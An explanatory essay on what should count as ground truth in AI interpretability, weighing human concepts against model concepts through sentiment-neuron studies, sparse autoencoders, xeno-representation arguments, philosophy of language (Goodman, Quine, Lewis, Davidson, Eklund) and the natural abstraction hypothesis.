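# Human Concepts and Model Concepts: What Should Count as Ground Truth in Interpretability

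## What interpretability measures its answers against

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Most of these models are neural networks, large collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples but not what each part of the network comes to represent, so researchers have to work that out afterwards by experiment.

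A typical finding pairs a part of a model with a description, such as "this part detects borzois". To check the description, a researcher needs a correct answer to compare it with, called the ground truth. When a program names dog breeds in photographs, the ground truth is the breed of the dog, but nobody has settled what the ground truth is for a claim about the inside of that program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open question whether explanations of a model's mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all. In the meantime, most researchers check their descriptions against concepts that people already have.

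### The sentiment unit

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) is a well-known early example. The three OpenAI researchers trained a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels marking which were favourable. One of the 4,096 numbers in the model's internal state still tended towards one value after positive film reviews and another after negative ones. The researchers called this number the sentiment unit, after the usual term for whether a text is favourable or unfavourable.

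While a network processes a review, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each of its layers, or stages. Each place in the list is a neuron, and the sentiment unit is a single neuron. Researchers also treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, where a direction is a weighted mixture of neurons. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found such a direction in newer models, with positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other. "Feature" is a looser word for any pattern in the activations that stands for something. A unit is the neuron, direction or feature that an interpretation is about. A concept is a way of grouping cases that someone or something can reuse, whether or not it has a name.

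To look for a unit, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a labelled property (here, positive or negative) from the activations. Radford and his colleagues noticed their unit by checking which neurons such a classifier relied on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that needs no labels in advance. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and the researcher then reads the texts on which an item is active and names it, for example "praise". These dictionaries have faults too. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation to see what effect this has. When Radford and his colleagues held the sentiment unit at its positive end during writing, the model produced rave reviews of hammocks and trousers. At the negative end, it produced complaints with an occasional kind sentence.

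### Four candidates for ground truth

Suppose a unit in a model is usually "on" (above a threshold) for positive film reviews and off for negative ones. At least four things could serve as the ground truth for whether "sentiment" is the right description of the unit, and they may not agree. All the numbers in the table are invented, and are based on 1,000 imaginary film reviews, of which readers labelled 500 positive and 500 negative.

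| Ground truth | Invented test | Invented result | Is "sentiment" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels given by people | Compare the unit with the readers' labels | On for 455 of the positive reviews, off for 455 of the negative: 91% agreement | Yes, nearly |
| What the model computes | Have the model sort the reviews, then hold the unit at its average value and repeat | 900 correct before, 895 after | No, the model's sorting hardly depends on it |
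| The structure of the world | Compare the unit with whether each reviewer would recommend the film to a friend | 96% agreement | No, "would recommend" fits better |
| Usefulness for a purpose | Count the positive reviews; find every unhappy customer | Counts 500, which is exact; misses 45 of 500 | Yes for counting, no for finding |

Labels are the default because they are easy to collect and anyone can repeat the comparison. The real sentiment unit matched them very well. A threshold on that one neuron sorted film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons together. But a unit could match the labels by tracking another property that tends to go along with praise. In the invented case, tone and recommendation differ in 100 reviews: a fond review of a film the writer would tell friends to skip, for example, or a grumbling review of one worth seeing. The unit agrees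 with the recommendation in 75 of those 100. A researcher who collected only sentiment labels would see 91% agreement and stop before finding this.

Labels also cannot show whether the model uses the unit, so researchers turn to interventions. Tigges and colleagues' result is striking.

Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction from a model's activations as it classified one-sentence film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. At that rate, a model that scored 90% where guessing gives 50% would fall to about 60%. Nearly half of the loss came from deleting the direction at commas alone, because the model summarizes the sentiment of the preceding words there. No reader would label a comma as positive, so a comparison with word-by-word labels would have counted that activity as error.

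Other interventions give weaker evidence. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the 2017 sentiment neuron. They found that a sentiment classifier working from the network's activations performed almost as well without it, and did better with 100 random neurons than with the sentiment neuron. This shows that information about sentiment is spread widely through the network, but not that the network doesn't use the neuron when it generates text, since the classifier is a separate program.

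The size of an effect also depends on what the researcher compares it with. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) took eight emotion directions, such as joy, anger and fear, from two small Qwen models. A probe given only the scores on those eight directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.66% accuracy in one model and 90.70% in the other. Removing the directions lowered the models' accuracy on tweets by 9.33 and 9.67 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. But the emotion directions carry more of the activation than random ones, so removing them disturbs the model more. When the researchers matched the size of the disturbance, the extra loss from removing the emotion directions fell to 2.39 and 1.10 points. On sentences from film reviews it was 0.66 and 0.57 points, which was not statistically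 significant after correction for the number of tests. An intervention also shows only that something changed, so a person still has to describe the change, and here the description was again "positive" or "negative".

The third candidate is the process that produced the text, rather than the labels or the model. A model trained to predict reviews should do better if its activations track the things that shape a review. Radford and his co-authors guessed that this is why their unit exists, and Tigges and colleagues call sentiment a variable in the process that generates the data. On this view a unit is right if it tracks a real variable, whether or not anyone has a word for it. But only variables reflected in the training data are relevant. The 2017 model was no better than standard methods on Yelp reviews of businesses, and Radford and colleagues suggest that hospitality, location and atmosphere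 matter there but hardly appear in product reviews. A deeper difficulty is that somebody has to propose the variables to test, and people propose the ones they can think of. In the table, for example, "would recommend" won because the imaginary researcher thought to ask about it.

Judging explanations by their usefulness avoids that difficulty because it doesn't require a single answer. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring explanations by end tasks, such as whether they helped someone debug a model faster. The result then depends on the task. When Khan and colleagues added their emotion scores to a classifier that already had the model's own output, accuracy on tweets rose by 6.26 points for the smaller model and 1.55 for the larger. When they applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to Amazon reviews,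 the scores raised accuracy by 0.52 points for the smaller model and lowered it by 0.30 for the larger. A measure can also be useful by luck. The invented unit gets the total number of positive reviews exactly right because its 45 false alarms happen to cancel its 45 misses.

### The human-concept standard

Under the human-concept standard, an interpretation is correct to the extent that the unit matches a concept people already have. Defenders of this standard may be making either of two claims. The descriptive claim, which experiments can support or undermine, is that units in trained models mostly match human concepts. The sentiment unit is evidence for this claim, while the many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things with no connection a person can see, are evidence against it. The normative claim is that units should match human concepts, either because engineers ought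 to build models that way or because only a matching unit counts as understood.

Neither claim implies the other. Someone could accept that most units match no familiar concept and still insist on explanations in familiar terms, because a doctor or a judge has to act on them. It would also be consistent to hold that nearly every unit has a human counterpart, but that interventions, not resemblance to human concepts, determine whether an interpretation is correct.

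In practice, researchers conflate the two claims, partly because of their vocabulary. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that need not have a natural human description, yet they use "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. A catalogue of features in that sense will contain only representations that match human concepts, whatever else the model represents. Researchers' search habits have the same effect. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, warn that researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks and are poor judges of whether they have. Their example is the sentiment neuron, which they regard as a machine concept that partly overlaps with the human one, and they would give it a new word.

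### Two circles, and whose concepts are in them

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used a diagram of two overlapping circles in a 2022 keynote at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. H contains the concepts humans have, and M contains the concepts machines have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe the overlap, M∩H, as knowledge that people and machines share, H−M as knowledge only people have, and M−H as knowledge found only in machines. They complain that interpretability researchers have tried to "shoehorn" all of M into the overlap. Kim's stated aim, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), is to enlarge the overlap by developing a language between people and machines.

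Kim's standard example of M−H is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which commentators found very strange. Placing the move in M−H is a conjecture, because a single surprising move shows that the program had found something but isn't enough to show a reusable concept behind it. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) gave different evidence against treating M as if it were H. For years researchers had explained image classifiers by highlighting the pixels that seemed to matter. In 2018 she and her colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights, which made its predictions random, and the highlighted images looked virtually the same as before. "We pretended M is H because we didn't have anything better," she said. The experiment shows that an explanation in terms people find natural can have almost nothing to do with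 the model, but it doesn't show how much M−H contains.

The diagram also assumes a rule for when two concepts are the same, and that rule depends on which of the four candidates is used. The invented unit falls in the overlap as "sentiment" if concepts are matched by their labels, and as "would recommend" if they are matched by the structure of the world. If nobody had thought of recommendation, the same unit might have been placed in M−H. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would turn out to differ on careful inspection, which makes the border a matter of degree.

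H is no more uniform than M. Kim, who is Korean, gives the example of *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly between people, though the English word "affection" does not really capture it. Hewitt and colleagues add the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a cosiness that often includes company. Chess players see forks and pins on the board that a beginner does not. Experts also differ among themselves. Kim points out that good doctors disagree, and Kim and colleagues expect that even specialists from the same school, working on the same project, would want to understand their subject in different ways.

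Whoever builds a benchmark has to choose whose judgments count as correct. The film-review labels in much of this research come from workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Tigges and colleagues had GPT-4, another language model, label words as positive, neutral or negative for one of their tests, with only a cursory check by a person. The score from that test measures how closely one model's sentiment direction agrees with another model's labels.

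## Arguments over whether any set of concepts is privileged

The choice of whose labels to use would matter less if one set of concepts were correct for all people and machines. Philosophers were arguing about whether such a set exists long before neural networks, mostly using examples about colours and foreign languages. Their arguments apply to interpretability because a researcher who names a unit similarly needs a reason to prefer one of the many descriptions that fit the evidence.

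### Grue and the choice of directions

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not observed before then. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald dug up in 2030 would be green according to the first generalization and blue according to the second.

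Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", to answer the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition combines two ordinary colours with a date. *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* defines "bleen" as blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. "Grue" and "bleen" together then cover the same four cases as "green" and "blue".

| Observed before t? | In green/blue words | In grue/bleen words |
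|---|---|---|
| Yes | Green | Grue |
| Yes | Blue | Bleen |
| No | Green | Bleen |
| No | Blue | Grue |

Read from right to left, the table shows that an object is green if it is grue and someone observes it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. To a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" seems artificial because its definition includes a date.

Descriptions of units have alternatives of this kind. Suppose a researcher tests a unit only on reviews under 1,000 words and finds it active on praise. The results fit both "praise" and "praise in short reviews and complaint in long ones". Testing some long reviews would decide between these two, but there will always be some other condition that the researcher has not varied.

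Directions in a model's activations have the same symmetry. Take two perpendicular directions of equal length, a and b, and suppose that a tracks praise and b tracks formal writing. Define their sum and difference, scaled to keep the length the same:

s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

Adding and subtracting these equations gives the original directions back, by the same formulas:

a = (s + d)/√2 and b = (s − d)/√2

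The activation 3a + 1b is therefore also about 2.83s + 1.41d, since (3 + 1)/√2 is about 2.83 and (3 − 1)/√2 is about 1.41. Both descriptions give the same point and contain the same information. Someone used to s and d would find praise an odd mixture of the two, just as someone used to a and b would find s an odd mixture of praise and formality.

Norton (2006) argues in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new* that this kind of symmetry is less damaging than it looks. In ordinary circumstances, further facts distinguish the two vocabularies, and a good account of induction can use those facts. Only methods that ignore them, such as counting past cases, cannot choose between the vocabularies.

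Networks often provide such facts. Many contain a step that replaces every negative number with zero. If a and b are single neurons, this step turns 3a − 1b into 3a. The same activation is about 1.41s + 2.83d, which has no negative numbers, so a network that applied the step to s and d would leave it unchanged. The real network applies the step to a and b, so it behaves differently. The data can also favor one pair over the other. If most texts are either full of praise or formal, and few are both, then describing a typical activation takes one number with a and b but two with s and d. Sparse autoencoders are trained to find descriptions that use few numbers, on the assumption that shorter descriptions are better.

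The network's wiring does not always favour one pair of directions over another. If one layer passes only weighted sums to the next, a researcher could rewrite the activations in terms of s and d, adjust the next layer's weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs. The data may still favour one pair. Directions are therefore not all equal, but they differ because of facts about the network and its data, which could just as easily favour a pair that nobody has a word for.

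### Translation and natural properties

W. V. Quine raised a related problem about meaning in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and translates it as "rabbit". But "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit too, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one only helps if the linguist has already translated "is the same as". A linguist who takes "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part could translate that phrase as "is part of the same rabbit as", and the speakers' answers would still fit. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say or do, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

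Quine claims that no possible evidence can decide between some rival interpretations. The invented film-review case is different, because a researcher could decide between "sentiment" and "would recommend" by collecting reviews in which the two differ. A unit in a language model might be an example of what Quine means. It could be described as "this review is positive" or as "positive words are likely to follow", and if the two go together in every text, no experiment can separate them. The unit's meaning would then be indeterminate, but the researcher could still report exactly when the unit is active and what changes when it is removed.

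David Lewis thought the world favours some concepts. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he treats a property as any class of things, however miscellaneous. Being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including merely possible ones. On this definition, any two things share infinitely many properties, so sharing a property means little, and almost all properties make no difference to what causes what. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of natural properties, which make things resemble each other and give them their causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis lists "grue" among the words that correspond to no genuine universal.

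Lewis also used naturalness to answer the problem of rival interpretations. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, he came to hold that an interpretation must do more than fit the evidence, and that it is more "eligible" if it assigns words more natural referents. Applied to a unit in a model, this would favour the label "praise" over "praise in short reviews and complaint in long ones".

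Lewis's theory of natural properties gives the human-concept standard less support than it may seem to. According to the encyclopedia entry *Natural Properties*, Lewis expected physics to identify the perfectly natural properties. Praise and borzois will not be among them, so they could be natural only to a lesser degree, and so could a grouping that a model has found and people have not. Not everyone accepts that perfectly natural properties exist. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham rework Lewis's accounts of laws, reference and other matters so that they don't require such properties.

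If Lewis is right, human concepts may be better founded in some subjects than in others. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* conjectures that a more capable AI would probably keep something like our concept of a dog, because there may be no better way to predict which animals are dogs. Physicists, by contrast, have repeatedly replaced their theoretical concepts since ancient Greece, and a machine that continued this process could end up with concepts we lack. Experiments are needed to test whether learners do converge in this way.

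### Alien languages and Davidson's objection

The rival concepts so far all work in a familiar way, by sorting things into those that have a property and those that don't. In *Alien Structure* (2024), the philosopher Matti Eklund asks whether a language could differ more deeply. His handout *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024) describes an explorer who visits a planet whose inhabitants have successful science but use no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and whose words fit none of our categories. They find it incredible that reality could contain objects with properties. Eklund calls a language alien if its meanings have a kind of structure that no familiar language has. Extra vocabulary is not enough. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, he says that an imaginary language by Jorge Luis Borges, which has a verb "to moon" in place of the noun, is strange but not alien, because verbs are familiar.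 Mahant (2025), reviewing *Alien Structure*, notes that even some human languages may express concepts that others cannot translate.

By this test, most candidates for M−H are not alien. A dictionary item that is active on some texts and not others works like an adjective, even if no language has that adjective. Eklund's possibility would matter if a model's representations did not take the form of properties at all, because every method that searches for features assumes that they do.

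Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, partly because it would be surprising if the languages we know exhausted the possibilities. But examples are hard to give, because an alien sentence explained in English looks like a familiar sentence in disguise, and without an explanation nobody can tell whether it means anything. He replies that this difficulty does not show that there are no alien languages. He also leaves open what they would imply about the world. Familiar and alien descriptions might compete, reality might contain both kinds of structure, or it might contain neither and suit both descriptions equally well. Our way of describing things would be privileged only if the two compete and ours is the better one.

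Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. He identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or a group of languages that translate into one another, so a different scheme would be a language that we cannot translate. The usual reason for counting it as a language is that it fits experience. But for a theory to fit all possible evidence is for it to be true, so an alien scheme would have to be, in Davidson's words, "largely true but not translatable". He then appeals to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each of its sentences, a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p", where p translates s into our own language. Davidson concludes that we cannot understand truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation, and so have no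 way to recognize such a scheme.

Davidson does accept that translation can partly fail, since local breakdowns make sense against a background of successful translation. When a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and says "look at that handsome yawl", we conclude that he uses "yawl" in an unusual way, because we assume that he can see the boat. All interpretation depends on such assumptions, because we have to take a speaker to be right about most things before we can find any particular mistake or odd usage. Even then, no rule decides whether the speaker has a different concept or a different opinion.

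Some philosophers think even this gives translation too much weight. In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, Hernández Iglesias argues that the claim that languages can't be mutually untranslatable conflicts with any explanation of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. He thinks Davidson's own programme is better off without this claim, and he isn't defending conceptual relativism.

Davidson's argument would count against the possibility of a model that shared no concepts with us. Language models share many concepts with us, since they learn mostly from human writing and we can read what they write. An odd unit in an otherwise intelligible model is one of the local failures of translation that he allows.

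### Naming a unit before interpreting it

Davidson's interpreter also starts with only the sentences a speaker accepts as true. Interpretability researchers have more evidence, because they can measure a unit and change it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that they can do both before anyone knows what the unit represents. The paper separates designation, which picks out a unit so that others can find and test it, from interpretation, which describes what the unit represents in terms people understand. Coordinates or a repeatable procedure are enough for designation. Biologists already work this way with animals. TweetyBERT, a model trained on recordings of canary song, identifies notes, syllables and phrases that nobody can translate.

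This distinction also answers part of Davidson's challenge by showing how someone could have evidence about a unit without translating it. A follower of Davidson could still say that the researcher has found a cause but has no grounds to call it a meaning. Pierucci and colleagues require a representation to track some regularity across contexts and to take part in the computation in a reproducible way. A thermostat's metal strip does both. A representation that meets these requirements is a concept in the modest sense of a reusable grouping, but this doesn't show that the model means anything by it.

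Naming a concept is not enough to understand it either. The philosophy paper *How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026) gives the example of angels who use the word "flurg". We could stipulate that our word F refers to whatever "flurg" refers to, and then talk about it in English. Eklund replies that F would not represent it the way the angels do. The paper argues that human language can represent anything that any language can, but that we may lack the mental capacity to grasp it directly. We would know that F stands for whatever the angels mean, much as a researcher knows that "item 4,117" stands for whatever makes that item active.

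### Whether understanding AI needs new words

Hewitt and colleagues want to go further and turn such names into working vocabulary. They treat interpretability as a communication problem, in which people need words for machine concepts and machines need words for human ones. A useful word leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations without becoming as vague as "thing". A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would be too specific. They have trained a few such words into a language model, but they support their position mainly by argument, and they answer four opposing views.

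One view is that the gap between human and model concepts will close on its own, because larger models keep getting better at human tasks. Hewitt and colleagues reply that small changes to an input, sometimes one meaningless word, can still change a model's answer drastically, and that superhuman systems will have abilities that people lack. The sensitivity to small changes is good evidence that current models group cases differently from us, though the claim that it will persist is a forecast. The point about superhuman systems is weaker, because a system can outperform people without using new concepts. Pierucci and colleagues mention that an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture on Erdős's unit-distance problem in 2026, and that outside mathematicians then checked and analysed the argument. People could follow a result they had not managed to reach themselves, but this doesn't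 show what concepts the model used to find it.

Other critics say that existing words are enough, because a longer description can always stand in for a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues agree that a description may be possible for any concept, but call it cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good practical argument for new words, but it does not support the claim in their paper's title that we *can't* understand AI with our existing vocabulary. If a description is available, the new word is an abbreviation of it. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

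A third group would rather have a complete map of a model's features and circuits, the groups of parts that work together. Critics reply that such maps will not scale to large models, and would not be enough if they did. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it. But the worm is harder to study than an artificial network, where a researcher can read every number, change any of them and run the same input again. The worm example also doesn't show whether maps will scale to large models, which is an engineering question.

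Finally, some researchers regard an exact account of the mechanism, with as little abstraction as possible, as the ideal. Hewitt and colleagues ask which level of detail would be exact: layers, circuits, single neurons, the program code, the chip, or the atoms in the chip. Their objection succeeds because any explanation has to leave things out. Someone with a full list of a model's weights could predict every output without being able to explain any of them. But this doesn't show that the useful abstractions must be words, since physicists often explain things with equations and graphs.

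### The case for xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues make the boldest claim about what lies outside human concepts. They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to a concept they have. Their H is therefore narrower than the circle in Kim's diagram, which also contains human concepts that the model lacks. What remains is

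X = M minus H

and they call its members xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". In support, they offer an argument about sizes of infinity, which runs as follows.

1. Let Z be the set of all possible activations at some layer. Treat it as infinite, as mathematicians usually do when they let activations vary continuously.
2. A property is any subset of Z. An activation has the property if it is in the subset.
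3. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. One endless numbered list can hold every such string, with the one-symbol strings first, then the two-symbol strings, and so on.
4. Each description picks out at most one property, so a numbered list can also hold every property that has a description.
5. No numbered list can hold every subset of an infinite set, as Georg Cantor proved. To see why, take a sequence of different activations z1, z2, z3 and so on. Build a new property that includes z1 only if the first property on the list leaves it out, includes z2 only if the second leaves it out, and continue in this way. The new property differs from every property on the list.
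6. Some properties therefore have no description.

The recipe in step 5 cannot be one of the descriptions on the list, because it refers to everything the whole list picks out. If it were description 50, for example, z50 would have the new property only if it did not. So the recipe does not defeat the argument, though it may look like a finite description of the new property.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite and Cantor's theorem no longer gives the result. Pierucci and colleagues rely on description length instead. With N possible states there are 2^N properties. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 states and so about 10^308 properties. There are only about 10^143 strings of up to 100 letters and spaces, so nearly all the properties lack a description that short, although one could in principle specify any of them by answering yes or no for each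 of the 1,024 states.

The argument is sound, but it concerns possible properties, nearly all of which are arbitrary divisions of the space of activations. Lewis made the same observation in 1983, calling the properties that English can specify an "infinitesimal minority" and adding that almost all the others are causally irrelevant. Pierucci and colleagues concede the point and say that a trained model uses only a selected subset of these properties, and that whether any that it uses lie outside human concepts is an empirical question.

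The cardinality argument cannot apply to any property that a real model uses, because a trained network is a finite object. Writing out all its weights and adding "the activations for which this unit exceeds 0.5" would give a finite description of the property, even if it ran to billions of digits. The same is true of any unit that researchers designate, since a designation is a finite description. Such descriptions aren't human concepts, so X may still have members, but the argument gives no reason to think so.

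Pierucci and colleagues also argue that interpretability keeps finding familiar concepts, despite the many possible ways to represent things, because researchers look for them. They are addressing a puzzle like the one raised by the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked why we see no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. A probe needs labels, and other methods start from a fixed vocabulary or from a trait that someone has described in words. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge it successful when people can name what it finds.

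Suppose a method detects half of the familiar units in a model but only 1% of the unfamiliar ones. In a model with 900 familiar units and 100 unfamiliar ones, it finds 450 familiar units and 1 unfamiliar one, so 99.8% of its findings are familiar. In a model with 100 familiar units and 900 unfamiliar ones, it finds 50 familiar units and 9 unfamiliar ones, so 85% of its findings are still familiar. A long list of familiar units is therefore weak evidence that most of a model's units are familiar.

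It is also not evidence that most of a model is unrecognizable. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between human and model concepts, because models learn from human text. The objection that the search is biased also applies less to sparse autoencoders than to probes, because sparse autoencoders need no labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) explains that a language model usually writes the descriptions of the features afterwards. The preference for human concepts enters mainly at that stage, so researchers can still test whether the features without good descriptions do anything.

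Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for such tests. Researchers must be able to find the unit again across a defined set of contexts. Interventions on it must change the computation or the model's behaviour. Descriptions of it must be weak or keep changing while the unit itself stays stable. They also recommend comparing each intervention with random changes of the same size and confirming effects on new data, because anyone who searches through enough units will find some striking effect by chance.

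The first two criteria would suit any unit. The third is supposed to identify a xeno-representation, but a unit meets it whenever the people or programs trying to describe it fail. They could fail because no human concept exists for the unit or because nobody has yet thought of the right description. The paper's examples, all hypothetical, show how uncertain the border is. The "echoid" makes distant words in a text more likely to share a spelling feature. Pierucci and colleagues call this regularity arbitrary but say that people could describe it completely, which seems to put it in H by their own definition.

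### Requiring a unit to do a concept's work

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben proposes a test for claims that a unit represents a human concept, and Ronge and colleagues adopt it. The unit must be active when the input contains instances of the concept, and manipulating the unit must change the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction. In Freiesleben's example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it.

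The second condition rules out many labels that the human-concept standard would accept. The invented film-review unit matched readers' labels closely, but the model sorted the reviews almost as well without it, so by Freiesleben's definition it does not represent sentiment for that task. Labels for sparse-autoencoder features also need this check because, as Ronge and colleagues point out, they usually describe the texts that activate a feature, not what the feature does. When the researchers tried to steer a Llama model with such features, the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

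The test can wrongly reject "addition" as a description of part of a network if the network has a backup for addition, because removing the main part may then change little. It can't distinguish "praise" from a grue-like rival if both play the same role in every case anyone tries. It also needs a concept to start from, so it can show that "sentiment" is the wrong description but can't supply a better one, and it can't be applied to a unit that has no candidate concept.

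### Explanation for a human audience

None of these arguments shows that human concepts have a special place in the world or in a trained network. The best case for them is that people need to be able to use an explanation. Someone who asks why a model refused a loan or flagged a scan wants an answer that will help them judge the next case. If the answer depends on a distinction they cannot draw, they can repeat it but not apply it. Quine thought that relying on our own concepts was unavoidable. In a passage that Davidson quotes, he says that we cannot understand or translate a foreign sentence without fitting its unfamiliar pattern to ours.

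This is a good reason to accept the normative claim that explanations should use terms people can understand, but it does not support the descriptive claim about units. What a unit responds to, and what happens when someone removes it, do not depend on who is asking. A researcher may help a listener by giving a unit the nearest familiar name and still describe the unit wrongly.

Unlike the human-concept standard, the argument does not require concepts that people *already* have. Davidson's example is simultaneity, which relativity redefined. Physicists had to learn the new concept, and they explained it to each other in the languages they already spoke. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that new words should name concepts people can learn with help but not yet alone, a range they draw from the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. This range differs from person to person, so an explanation that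 suits a chess grandmaster may be useless to a beginner. Some units may be beyond everyone's range. A researcher could still tell a doctor or a judge when such a unit is active and what it changes, and the doctor or judge would have to decide whether that was enough to act on.

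## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

If every good learner ended up with the same concepts, the choice between human and model concepts would hardly matter. A description of a unit in human terms would also describe it in the model's terms, and the descriptive claim behind the human-concept standard would be true. Some researchers have tried to prove under what conditions learners must agree, and others have measured how far trained networks agree with one another and with people.

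### Natural abstractions or alien thoughts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the world itself favours certain summaries and that many different kinds of mind will find roughly the same ones. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, contain nearly all the information that helps predict what the gas as a whole will do next. Any mind that needed to predict this would do well to track those numbers. The idea resembles Lewis's natural properties, but it is also a prediction about which summaries learners will find.

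Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects the opposite. Wentworth quotes him in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) as calling the thought of an AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Yudkowsky thinks that even if we could read the numbers inside a model, what they encode would probably not translate into human thought. Wentworth believes this accounts for most of their disagreement. If natural abstraction failed badly, he writes, nobody could reliably put a human instruction or value into a machine's terms, and a 99% probability of doom would seem reasonable to him. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about this.

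A reply to the essay, apparently by Yudkowsky, narrows the dispute. The writer would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects more divergence in concepts to do with action, and the most in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand". Ease is not a property of the environment, so a machine with nothing like effort might have no such category. He thinks human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, also depend on the thinker in this way.

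Another commenter objects that an AI that has to predict people will need to represent what they value, whatever its own goals are. Both commenters could be right, since a zoologist can know what a bat finds easy without sorting her own tasks by that standard. The natural abstraction hypothesis could therefore hold for electrons and dogs but fail for the concepts a machine uses to manage its own thinking, so evidence about one kind may not apply to the other.

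### When translation is guaranteed

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee one mind's concept can be expressed in another's terms. A latent variable is a quantity that a learner uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a die. Given two observations, X1 and X2, Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

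- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X1 gives no further information about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. Let X1 and X2 be the exact states of two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium. Temperature meets the redundancy condition closely because it can be measured from either portion. It comes close to meeting the mediation condition because, once the temperature is known, the positions of the molecules in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in the other. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets the redundancy condition, because almost any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. It probably fails the mediation condition, because the patches also share the same lighting.

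The theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob. It assumes that they assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, that they agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2, and that each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of Bob's latent determines the value of hers, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which makes it a natural latent.

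In the first half of the proof, Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, so X1 alone determines its value, and so does X2. The value is therefore something the two observations share, and by mediation, everything they share passes through Bob's latent, which must contain it. In the second half, Alice's latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob might use. Bob can use X1 itself, because someone who already knows X1 learns nothing more about X2 by looking at X1 again, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X2 too, which makes it redundant. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can work out the other's latent from their own.

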